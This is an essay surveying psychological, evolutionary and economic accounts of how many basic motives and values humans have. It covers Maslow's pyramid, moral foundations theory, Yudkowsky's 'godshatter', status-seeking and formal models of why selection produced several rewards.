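Another way to count is to start from evolution. In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) revised the pyramid that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943, which runs from physiological needs through safety, affection and esteem to self-actualization, the fulfilment of one's creative potential. Their version has seven motives: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They reached this number by asking which problems an animal like us had to solve to survive and reproduce, and when in life each problem comes up, rather than by studying a sample of people. They dropped self-actualization because they saw no distinct function for it and think the motives for status and mating largely cover it.

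An experiment by Harry Harlow provides evidence that some motives are separate. He raised rhesus monkeys in isolation with two artificial mothers, one soft and one made of wire, and the monkeys preferred the soft one even when only the wire one fed them. Behaviourists had supposed that infants come to want contact because they associate it with food, in which case the monkeys should have preferred the wire mother. This is better evidence than a correlation between ratings, because Harlow separated food from contact. It supports at least two drives, one for each, but doesn't show that there are seven.

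The seven needs also aren't meant as a list of what people want for its own sake. In *Pyramid Power*, the same team's reply to its critics, Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010) include a need only if it has clear links to reproductive fitness over a long stretch of human evolution and applies to people everywhere. They grant that people may feel other desires much more strongly than the need for status or for a mate. They leave out the search for meaning and wisdom, for example, because making sense of the world helps with every other need. That may well be why humans evolved to be curious, but an astronomer can still want to understand distant galaxies for its own sake, and the pyramid omits that ultimate motive. One evolutionary problem could also have given rise to two ultimate motives, since love and jealousy might both help people keep a mate.

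The number of ancestral problems also depends on how finely we divide them. Kenrick and his colleagues treat finding a mate and keeping one as two problems, but hunger and thirst as parts of one. They argue that different problems often need different solutions, and therefore separate systems in the mind. But drinking doesn't relieve hunger, so by that standard hunger and thirst should count separately too. We could also divide more coarsely, into survival and reproduction, or stop at the single problem of leaving copies of one's genes. Selection acted on all of these at once, so we can't use it to decide which level to count at.

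Other psychologists count needs by what people require to flourish. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, a review of the scales that measure needs, describes a prominent theory of this kind that has just three: autonomy, competence and relatedness. This theory needn't conflict with the pyramid, since a person may be worse off without something even if evolution did not give her a separate drive for it.

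### Kinds of right and wrong

Moral psychologists count only the considerations that lead people to judge an act right or wrong. According to moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others, evolution prepared humans to learn several kinds of moral concern, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers identified these by looking for concerns that appear in many cultures and make evolutionary sense. In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), Graham and colleagues tested a 30-item questionnaire online with more than 34,000 adults and found that five factors fitted the answers better than fewer did. In 2023, several of the same researchers split fairness into equality and proportionality, bringing the total to six.

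*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) identifies seven values. Its theory, "morality as cooperation", uses the mathematics of games in which everyone can gain to identify the recurring problems of living together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. The last four are ways of settling conflicts without a damaging fight. Unlike moral foundations theory, this list treats bravery and respect for property as separate values and does not include purity as such.

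To test the prediction, Curry and his colleagues read anthropologists' accounts of ethics in 60 societies, from over 600 sources, Quartz reported. They found 962 cases in which an account described one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and in 961 of them the behaviour was described as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

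This is strong evidence that people approve of these behaviours very widely, though it comes from what anthropologists chose to write down. It is weak evidence that people have exactly seven values, because the researchers were looking for those seven behaviours and could not have found an eighth. They could also have reported a single value, cooperation. A summary in TVOL (2018), an online magazine about evolution, calls morality "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon" and says everyone agrees that cooperating is right. But it is the theorists who classify all seven as cooperation. A villager may think that she should feed her brother because he is her brother, and return a goat because it belongs to her neighbour, without seeing either as an instance of anything more general.

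Questionnaires don't settle which list is right. *Mapping morality with a compass*, a 2019 paper by Curry and two colleagues, compared a new questionnaire for the seven with the one for the five foundations. Across four studies, the data supported the seven-factor model and not the five-factor one. That counts against the older questionnaire, but the newer one had an advantage because its items were written to measure seven things.

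### Is it all harm?

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) that moral judgement has a single basis, the perception of harm. In their view, an act seems wrong to the extent that it looks like someone intentionally causing damage to a vulnerable victim, whether or not the harm is real. People who condemn blasphemy may believe that it damages souls or weakens society, while those who tolerate it see no one hurt. On this account, purity and loyalty are areas in which people disagree about who gets hurt, rather than extra foundations.

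The two sides interpret a study by Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) differently. The researchers told 360 children and adults in Brazil and the United States stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmed no one, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of convention or taste, but most other participants thought them morally wrong. For these participants, how much an act bothered them predicted their judgement better than whether they thought it was harmful. Haidt took this to show that people can condemn an act without seeing harm in it.

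Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward replied in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that participants can see harm in an act the experimenter considers harmless. In five experiments they found that people tend to associate supposedly victimless wrongs with victims and suffering, even when they have to answer quickly. This makes it less likely that people invent a victim afterwards to defend their judgement. But it doesn't show that seeing a victim leads them to condemn the act, because disgust at the toilet-cleaning might produce both the condemnation and the impression of a victim.

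If "harm" covers a broken arm, a stained soul and an insulted nation, it may also be one word for several things, as "well-being" can be. Schein and Gray can answer that their theory still makes a definite claim, since it requires an agent, an intention and a victim. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that people have only one terminal value. Harming someone means taking away or damaging something that matters to her, such as her health, friends or freedom, so a person could judge every wrong by its harm and still care about many things for their own sake.

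In their 2008 paper, *Sentimentalist Pluralism*, Michael Gill and Shaun Nichols draw on psychologists' findings to argue that ordinary moral thinking is pluralist. They argue that people rely on several moral principles, with different emotions behind them, and don't derive these from a deeper principle. For example, someone may think she should keep a promise to a dead friend even if nobody will be better off, and also think she should help a stranger she has promised nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the paper for the claim that our ethical experience is of "apparently irreducible plural values".

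People might follow a single moral principle without knowing it, just as they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of their language. But linguists can write down many of those rules and check them against what speakers say. A monist would have to do the same, by stating the principle precisely enough that it can't be reinterpreted to fit each new case and showing that it predicts people's judgements. The most developed attempt uses perceived harm, which predicts judgements well when there is an obvious victim. It is harder to test on the flag in the toilet, because we have to know what a participant counts as harm before we can say what the theory predicts.

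## Why did evolution not give us a single desire to leave descendants?

Reproduction is an obvious candidate for a single principle behind human motives. Natural selection has only one criterion, inclusive fitness. A sweet tooth and a love of infants both became common because they increased it. If one criterion shaped all our desires, we might expect a single desire to result.

*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses "godshatter" to mean the many desires that evolution produced by selecting for a single criterion, reproductive success. Yudkowsky argues that early brains were too simple to pursue reproduction itself, so selection gave them other rewards, and those rewards remained when better brains evolved. The argument is informal, though others have modelled the same idea mathematically.

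### From one criterion to many rewards

Yudkowsky grants that a creature could want only to spread its genes. It would need no separate drive to eat, provided it knew that starving creatures leave no offspring. It would give up sweets once they harmed its chances of reproducing, and would have sex only to conceive. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she fell ill and used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and would then kill herself. The creature would also explore without a particular aim if it knew that doing so tends to help spread its genes.

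A creature whose only desire was to leave descendants would need to know what helps it do so. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently understood how doing favours for non-relatives, or making displays that handicap it, can help an animal reproduce. A creature that tried to maximise its fitness without this knowledge would do badly. In principle its genes could supply the knowledge, so that it was born believing, for example, that eating fatty food usually helps it leave descendants. But it would also need a brain that could reason from such beliefs, and for most of evolutionary history no animal had one.

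Suppose an animal eats an apple in autumn. Its body stores the sugar as fat, the fat keeps it alive through the winter, it mates in spring and it has young in summer. The animal can't foresee any of this. It also can't learn to eat apples by seeing how many grandchildren it has, since it would probably be dead before they were born. But if apples taste good, it will quickly learn where to find more. Selection therefore favoured brains that found certain immediate events rewarding, because those events had tended to lead to reproduction. Yudkowsky's examples include eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and having sex.

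Much later, our ancestors became able to plan. They could work out the consequences of actions they had never tried, and they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, for example, Scott Alexander writes that evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

An engineer might at this point have replaced the old rewards with a single goal and a list of facts about how to achieve it. Selection can't do this, because it works through changes to existing organisms, and each change has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears. A mutation that helped an animal plan how to get food would be useful immediately, but one that removed its hunger would probably kill it unless the knowledge to replace hunger arrived at the same time. Yudkowsky points out that no engineer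 would have built the retina backwards either. He thinks selection might produce pure reproducers if it had another billion years, so his argument is about our history and doesn't show that such creatures could never evolve.

Ignorance of genetics is one part of this argument, but it can't explain why a desire for descendants doesn't dominate all the others. People have long known that sex leads to children and that children grow up to have children of their own, and a strong desire for a large family would have served fitness fairly well. The rest of the argument helps explain why this desire isn't dominant. By the time anyone could form the idea of a descendant, the drives for food, sex and the care of infants were already producing descendants, so a further desire would have added less. Genes would also have had to attach a desire to an idea that each person has to learn, and it is not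 obvious that they can.

### Executing adaptations

Yudkowsky took the underlying idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they write that we should think of individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a mechanism that selection built because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. It operates whenever the right conditions occur, whatever the results are now. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They think it is a mistake to ask how she is increasing her fitness, and that we should ask instead what makes salt taste good to people and how this helped our ancestors get the salt they needed. They accept that some mechanisms pursue goals, but they expect goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

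In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the varied social behaviour within a species may come from animals applying one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides think people who write like this have mistaken what selection favours for what organisms pursue.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in each other. They attribute this to a mechanism that treats long and close contact in early childhood as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual desire. The mechanism protected our ancestors from inbreeding because they mostly grew up with their relatives, but on the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. Someone who thinks that people pursue fitness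 has to look for a hidden benefit, for example that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy, and with enough ingenuity can always find one.

The young people on the kibbutz knew who their parents were, and the knowledge did not make their playmates attractive. A chess program only executes instructions, yet we can sensibly describe it as trying to win. To describe these young people similarly, as trying to maximise their fitness but with false expectations about their environment, we would have to say that the mechanism itself "expected" the playmates to be siblings. But then we could describe anything an organism does as an attempt to maximise fitness, including a decision never to have children, and the description would tell us nothing about what anyone wants.

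Tooby and Cosmides also go further than Yudkowsky and claim that goals such as maximising fitness are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". This seems too strong. Nobody can measure their own inclusive fitness while they are alive, but one can pursue a goal without measuring it exactly. A chess program uses estimates to play to win, though it usually can't calculate from the opening position who will win. A biologist could decide to have as many descendants as possible, and would probably make some progress.

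Tooby and Cosmides raise a better difficulty in a footnote to their 1990 paper. The genes in one body don't all benefit from the same things. For example, mitochondrial genes normally pass only from mothers to their children, so a daughter can spread them and a son can't, while most other genes can spread through either. Someone whose only desire was to leave descendants would therefore have to know which of her genes' fitness to maximise.

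### What sugar and contraception show

Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and people badly needed them. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that human taste buds have stayed the same while the available food has changed. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. Bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply, but it doesn't taste worse as a result. According to LessWrong's entry on *adaptation executors*, if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

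Our craving for sugar doesn't adjust to what sugar does to us, even when we know what it does. This is good evidence about drives but little evidence about ultimate motives, because a woman whose only aim was to have descendants might still crave ice cream and regard the craving as a nuisance.

Contraception is better evidence about motives, because using it takes planning. A couple who use a condom know that sex can lead to children, and they act to prevent this while still wanting sex. So their desire for sex doesn't depend on believing it will give them a child, unlike the desire to drive to the chocolate shop, which depended on believing there was chocolate there.

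Even so, using contraception is compatible with wanting descendants above all else. Fitness depends on having offspring who survive and reproduce, so someone with this desire might space out her births, or have two children instead of five to give each a better start. It is harder to explain in this way why some people who could easily raise more children choose to have one or none, and why few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as will take them, although this would give them descendants for very little effort.

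Many people plan their lives around having children, and some may want descendants for their own sake. But even devoted parents spend money on holidays that could have gone towards another child. The case against fitness as people's only goal is therefore very strong, whether or not Yudkowsky is right about how people came to have other goals.

### How many values do the rewards give us?

Yudkowsky writes, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." The thousand is a figure of speech, and his argument gives no way to count the desires. It also doesn't show that they are separate ultimate motives, since many drives can serve a single desire for pleasure. On his account, planning brains worked out how to get the things that already rewarded them. Our ancestors may have wanted those things for their own sake, or only for the good feeling that followed. Every step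 he describes, from the first rewards to the arrival of planning, could have happened the same way in either case.

Yudkowsky thinks we want many things for themselves, and writes that we "learn for the love of learning". He may be right, but the fact that selection made learning rewarding doesn't establish that we want to learn for its own sake.

If people can also learn to want new things for their own sake, they may have more ultimate motives than evolved rewards. Someone may love Bach's music for its own sake, which would add an ultimate motive, or because it satisfies an older taste for pattern and surprise, which would not.

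Which of these desires people would endorse is a separate question. Wei Dai has objected that someone with many drives might keep only one value after reflection. Yudkowsky thinks it is good that we have so many desires, and that filling the universe with efficient replicators would be a poor use of it. He admits that he judges this by tastes for novelty and complexity that also evolved, but he doesn't think their origin is a reason to give them up.

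### Is social status a goal that evolution instilled?

If selection can only reward events close to the senses, we should not expect it to make people want anything as abstract as descendants. Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) offers status as a counterexample. Tyre was writing for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, who often cite condoms as evidence that evolution failed at a similar task. He thought that evolution had done remarkably well with status. What counts as high status varies greatly between cultures, and may be money, technical skill or military success. Yet people everywhere learn to recognise it, and some pursue it for decades through careers that did not exist in the ancestral environment.

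Tyre cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that a huge part of human activity is seeking status or associating with people who have it. If status lay behind most of what people do, their motives would be more unified than Yudkowsky's thousand shards suggest.

Readers objected that "status" is too vague to support this. If a man spends the evening with his friends, we can say he is improving his standing among them, and if he stays late at the office, we can say he wants a promotion. The idea does predict something, since most things he could do that evening would bring him no status, but it doesn't predict which of these two he will choose. Inclusive fitness, by contrast, is defined independently of what people seek, so we can tell when they fail to pursue it.

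Tyre himself raised a related worry in a footnote, that we may be using "status" as a name for whatever people turned out to pursue. One commenter who took up this worry had learned that being groomed marks status in some primates, but had felt no urge to be groomed more. People want the particular things that humans call status, and if our genes had made us seek slightly different things, we would have called those status instead.

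Others objected that status is only a proxy. Selection favoured the desire for it because high-status ancestors tended to leave more descendants, just as it favoured a taste for sugar because sugar kept people alive. If high status no longer brings many more children, this desire no longer does much to increase fitness either. This is a good objection to the claim that evolution achieved anything like its own "goal". But people could still want status for its own sake, which is what matters for counting their values.

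In a comment that appears to date from January 2026, Tyre called his post badly written and made a narrower claim. He agreed that evolution had not given people fitness as their only goal, but he rejected one explanation for this, that selection can attach desires only to things close to sensory evidence, such as the taste of sugar. Many sexual preferences fit that explanation. Heterosexual men tend to be attracted to visible signs of fertility, and a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. But Tyre couldn't think of similar sights and sounds that the desire for status could be attached to. People even seek prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

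Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of social instincts, replied that the senses are involved, but indirectly. He proposes an innate "Approval Reward", which occurs when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with us. He thinks it has to begin with people we meet in person and then spreads to similar situations, including online ones. It depends on an overlap between the idea of being happy oneself and the idea of someone else being happy, so the same mechanism wouldn't work for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness.

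Byrnes also doubts that status-seekers need a concept of status. In his example, Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. An observer can see that both would bring him status, but Bob may never have connected them. On Tyre's view, Bob may have one ultimate motive and two ways to satisfy it, while on Byrnes's view he may have two ultimate motives that both come from one drive. We could not easily test this by telling Bob that the table is no longer cool. He would probably lose interest on either view, because he could no longer imagine anyone admiring him for sitting there.

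The most helpful reply to Tyre's post distinguishes four things that he had treated as one. First, a person may be motivated by her understanding of the world rather than by direct sensation. Second, she may make plans that take years. Third, her actions in different settings may all serve one purpose. Fourth, her goal may exactly match something that we can define without looking at what people pursue. Status-seeking is good evidence for the first two. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the last two, which Tyre's examples don't show. A lawyer can spend twenty years trying to become a judge and still have a loose collection of motives, such as wanting respect from her colleagues, wanting to outdo her brother and disliking being told what to do.

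So the narrower claim still holds, and it removes one reason for thinking that evolution *could not* have given us a desire for descendants. That doesn't make it more likely that evolution did. Nor does the claim show that status is the only thing people want, since they also want sugar, sex and the safety of their children, and sometimes damage their reputations to get them.

### What earns status in 14 countries

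Finding out what earns status makes the term less vague. In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries how acts, traits and events affect a person's status and reputation among their peers. Participants rated items from a full list of 240 on a scale from −4 to +4, usually once for men and once for women. Being a trusted member of a group had the highest average rating (3.05), followed by being intelligent (2.96) and getting into a prestigious university (2.95). Being kind and having a good sense of humour were also in the top fifteen. Being known as a thief had the lowest rating (−3.30), below being dirty and being stupid.

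Ratings were largely similar across countries. The researchers later asked two small groups of Americans to rate the items for status alone or for reputation alone, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 or more with those from every country. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, because it gives us a description of status that doesn't depend on what people are seen to pursue. But the participants were mostly in their early twenties, and American undergraduates had suggested most of the items, which may be why university was rated so highly.

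The evidence that status is a single thing is weaker. Buss and colleagues expect people to have many specific mechanisms for judging one another, and compare them to our separate tastes for sugar, fat, salt and protein. What earns status also differs between men and women. Having a spouse who earned more than they did raised women's status and lowered men's, and acting feminine also had opposite effects. The researchers predicted that wealth, education, career success and hunting ability would matter more for men, but found this only for hunting ability.

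Some of the criteria for status may also be out of date. Physical strength still adds to a man's status, although the researchers know of no evidence that it makes a team of programmers more successful. If people admire strength because it was useful in ancestral hunting and fighting, then their judgements of status are themselves adaptations that they still act on in a new environment, as they do with the taste for sugar.

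Whether different cultures value the same thing depends on how abstractly we describe it. Canadians may admire skill at hockey, Europeans skill at football, and some Amazonian peoples success in chest-pounding duels. Buss and colleagues suggest that these could all be examples of one criterion, athletic prowess or formidability. We could go further and say that people admire whatever makes someone useful to others, which would also cover kindness and intelligence. But a Canadian boy who practises his slap shot every evening may want to be admired or may simply want to be good at hockey, and we can't tell which by asking other people whom they admire.

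## When do models of selection favour several goals over one?

Economists have tried to formalize the argument that early brains were too simple to pursue reproduction and so had to want other things. They ask when an animal with a taste for food or sex would leave more offspring than one that wanted only offspring, and find that the answer depends on what the animal can't know.

A toy case, made up for illustration, shows the basic idea. Suppose that eating fat adds 3 units of fitness, by helping an animal through the winter, and that getting the fat costs 1. One animal wants only fitness. It doesn't know what fat does, and gives a probability of 0.4 to a gain of 3 and 0.6 to a loss of 1. It therefore expects a gain of

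$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

This is less than what it would give up to get the fat, so it leaves the fat alone and misses a net gain of 2 units. A second animal, which has no beliefs about fitness, eats the fat because it likes it.

Now suppose fat becomes harmful and takes away 1 unit instead of adding 3. The animal that likes fat still eats it and loses 2 units in total, because eating it also uses up 1. The first animal still declines the fat, which is now the right choice, though it understands fat no better than before. A built-in liking is an advantage only if the animal's beliefs would have misled it and fat still has the effect it had when the liking evolved.

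The strength of the liking matters too. Suppose a third animal wants fitness but also gets 0.5 units of satisfaction from the taste of fat. It eats the fat when getting it means a loss of 1, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. If a leopard is standing over the carcass and the loss rises to 4, the animal stays away, which is the right choice because the fat is worth only 3. An animal that liked fat above everything else would try to get it anyway.

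### A liking that corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) analyse agents like the third animal in *Information, evolution and utility*. An agent gets one chance to accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. It succeeds (for example, by living long enough to reproduce) with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions, and the agent sees only a noisy signal of each. It gets a utility of 1 from success and *y* from eating itself. Agents with different values of *y* compete, and the value that leads to success most often takes over the population.

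The agent's main limitation is that it must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, however reliable the signal is. It can't learn to trust what it sees of a herd more than its impression that famine is unlikely. If it could interpret each signal correctly, selection would only need to make it want success. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction by comparing two kinds of mutation. A mutation can easily make carrots taste slightly better, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Far more mutations would have to go right to produce a brain that understands vitamin A from birth.

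The agent accepts when *y* + δ > 0, where δ is its own estimate of *p* − *q*. The best value of *y* satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

This condition concerns the occasions when eating and not eating look equally good to the agent, with its liking included. If eating is better on average on those occasions, a slightly stronger liking would help the agent, and if eating is worse, a slightly weaker one would. So an agent does best with no liking at all only if the two choices really are equally good on average when they look equally good to it. Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence, because for any fixed rule, nearly every way of generating the signals makes some liking or aversion useful.

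In one of their examples, *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. *p* is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it perfectly. When the two signals are equal, *p* averages 1/2, so eating beats not eating by an average of 1/6, though the agent rates them equally. The best strength for a liking for eating is 1/3. An agent that wants only success succeeds 50% of the time, and one that also has this liking succeeds about 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew *q* could reach 55.6%, so the liking recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

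How strongly an agent likes an act therefore depends on the agent's mistakes, and an act can be vital to fitness without the agent needing to like it. If an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it, it doesn't also need to like courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain why more people fear snakes than mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills you one time in 1,000, and otherwise you notice nothing unusual, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills you two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes you ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but anyone who survives it learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp safely learns nothing and keeps crossing it until a snake bites her, so an inborn fear of snakes is more useful.

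If this is right, the number of likings we have depends on how many things our ancestors systematically misjudged. Two creatures with the same needs could have different numbers of likings because one understood the world better.

Some of the terms in such a utility function do not look like values. Samuelson and Swinkels consider two ways to get a steak, by hunting or by eating one that is already there. They suppose that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but misjudged the benefits of eating, since they could learn little about the next famine from years of plenty. A strong liking for steak would send them on reckless hunts, while a weak one would let them pass up a steak in front of them. Selection can solve this by adding a penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical version, the best liking for steak is 1/8 and the best penalty is 1/4, so the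 total push towards eating is 3/8 when the steak is already there and only 1/8 when it must be hunted.

The penalty describes temptation, as when people are happier with the cashews in the pantry than on the coffee table. It is a separate term in the formula, with its own size and evolutionary cause. But nobody would list being away from uneaten cashews among the things people value for their own sake, so we can't count someone's values by counting the terms.

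The liking for steak is a better candidate for an ultimate motive. The agent gets its *y* from eating whether or not it believes that eating will help it reproduce, so its desire to eat doesn't depend entirely on its desire for success. But its utility function, like any other, doesn't distinguish wanting the steak from wanting only the pleasure of eating it.

The agent also still wants success, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that removing this desire would always make it less fit. Their result explains why offspring would not be our *only* goal, but leaves it puzzling that many people don't seem to want them much. This puzzle doesn't arise in the verbal argument, which starts from the assumption that early animals couldn't represent reproduction at all. The agent in this model can already estimate its chances of success.

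### Too few children to learn from

An animal might not need to understand nutrition if it could learn from results, by trying two diets and keeping the one that gave it more young. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain with a small example why this works badly. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the probabilities the other way round. An animal that knows nothing about either tries each once, and then commits itself to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. The chance that it settles on A is

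$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The first part is the chance that A wins outright, and the second is half the chance of a tie. So one animal in three ends up with the worse option. Animals born with a taste for A average about 1.67 offspring, and those that experiment average about 1.56 from the option they settle on. After ten generations, the line born with the taste would be about twice the size of the line that experiments.

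More trials would reduce the error, but no animal has enough offspring to provide them. An animal can eat thousands of meals, though, so if it already likes food, it can quickly learn which places have the most.

The argument comes from an earlier paper, Robson's (2001) *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, in which individuals face a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers whose payouts they don't know. His survey from the same year, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), explains more informally that each pull yields some rate of consumption, and that each rate of consumption yields offspring at some rate. If the individuals have a utility function that scores consumption by the offspring it tends to produce, a simple rule of thumb will lead them to the better lever without their having to form beliefs about the odds. Conversely, individuals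 following any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must choose as if they had this utility function.

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent misinterprets its evidence, while Robson's would interpret it well enough if it had more. In both models, earlier generations have in effect already tested the options, and the survivors inherit the result as a taste.

The argument for a taste also depends on what selection and the individual can each adapt to. Robson and Robalino describe a forager who has to choose which foods to look for and where. The effect of a varied diet on fertility may stay the same for thousands of generations, but the best place for berries changes every year. Selection can shape how much the forager wants each food, but not her knowledge of where this year's berries are. She therefore does best if she inherits the wants and works out where to search herself. How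 much she gains from berries may depend on how much meat she already has, and a single function covers all the foods together.

The foods are several goals only in the sense that they are separate inputs. The output is one number, which stands for the rate at which she can expect to have offspring. Robson compares this number to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. The program couldn't calculate to the end of the game, so it added up points for each side's remaining pieces and for features of the position. It would be odd to call a bishop and a rook two of the program's ultimate ends just because they scored separately.

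Robson also has an argument for putting everything on one scale. An animal with 20 possible meals could have a fixed response to each of the 190 pairs it might face. If it instead has a score for each meal and picks the higher, it needs only 20 scores. With 100 meals, it would need 4,950 responses or 100 scores. As long as comparing two scores takes little effort, animals that choose among many things would be simpler to build with a common scale. That is a reason to expect one scale for choice, but it has no bearing on whether the animal wants each thing for its own sake.

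Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, accuses Robson of inventing evolutionary problems that suit his mathematics. He finds it hard to believe that our ancestors faced anything like repeated gambles in which better ones occasionally appeared, and complains that Robson offers no evidence of this. But he doesn't think the project is circular, since Robson uses economics to predict what selection would produce, and the prediction could have contradicted the economists.

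The complaint is a fair criticism of the bandit model as history. Robson does cite an experiment in which great tits, small birds that forage for insects, had to choose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the best possible result. This shows that an animal can handle such a problem, though the experimenters set it. But the point about small samples doesn't depend on the bandit model, because a woman with four children can't use them to compare ten diets, whatever her environment.

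### How many terms does the sum have?

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why evolution did not give us "a utility function that is offspring alone". The individual in their model draws the right conclusions from what she observes, but she observes only local conditions, such as where the prey is. She does not know about features of the world that stay the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. Selection has instead adjusted her tastes to those features.

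Take their simplest example, with some numbers added. Suppose there is an ideal amount of fat to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. The experience of past generations points to an amount *s*, and the individual's own observations point to *t*. The best choice is a weighted average, λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is larger the more precise the ancestral information is compared with hers. Since she knows only *t*, she would eat that amount if she wanted only fitness. Rayo and Robson show that she chooses correctly if her utility from eating an amount *x* is

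$$U = y - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x - s)^2$$

where *y* is her fitness. Let *s* be 10, *t* be 6 and λ be 3/4. Wanting only fitness, she would eat 6. The second term has a weight of 3 and pulls her towards 10, so she eats 9, which is just what someone with both pieces of information would choose. As her own information improves, λ falls towards zero and the second term disappears.

Their general result has the same form. If the same circumstances make every action more worthwhile, and no action makes another less so, then the right choices follow from fitness plus one extra term for each kind of action. Someone who has to decide about food, shelter and mates would have four terms, one for fitness and one for each of the three decisions. Each extra term is stronger where ancestral experience is a better guide than her own. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more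 about polar bears than about rivers, even though the rivers are more dangerous in total because she has to cross so many. She rarely has a good reason to walk up to a bear but often has one to cross a river, so decisions about rivers are better left to her judgement.

The four terms may not be four ultimate motives, because, as Rayo and Robson point out, the formula is not unique. A woman's fitness depends on what she does and on the state of the world, so we could substitute those for *y* and write the same utility with no mention of offspring. One formula seems to describe a woman who wants children and several other things, and the other a woman who never thinks of children, yet both women make the same choices.

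The model also doesn't show that selection *had* to produce extra terms. An individual born with all the knowledge she could gain from her ancestors' experience would do equally well by wanting only offspring. An automaton with the right response built in for every situation would also do equally well. Rayo and Robson reject both as unrealistic descriptions of people, and say that the route evolution took may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of our ancestry. This modest conclusion depends mostly on the claim that people couldn't have inherited the knowledge directly, which Samuelson and Swinkels defend and Rayo and Robson mostly assume.

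### A single scale of happiness

The best-known model with only one reward comes from *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), by the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker. It treats happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions. A 2005 draft of the paper describes an agent who knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each result. But her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, since a brain is finite, and she can't tell two options apart if the difference in the happiness she expects from them is too small.

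These limits make it wasteful to spread happiness evenly over all possible outcomes. Suppose a forager's happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 1,000 pieces, and she can't detect differences below 0.01. If one tree yields 100 pieces on average and another yields 101, the difference in expected happiness is 0.001, so she can't tell which is better. Now suppose she is happy (1) if she gets at least 101 pieces and unhappy (0) otherwise, and luck shifts each tree's yield up or down by about 10. She then has a 50% chance of happiness at the better tree and a 46% chance at the other, a difference of 0.04, which she can detect.

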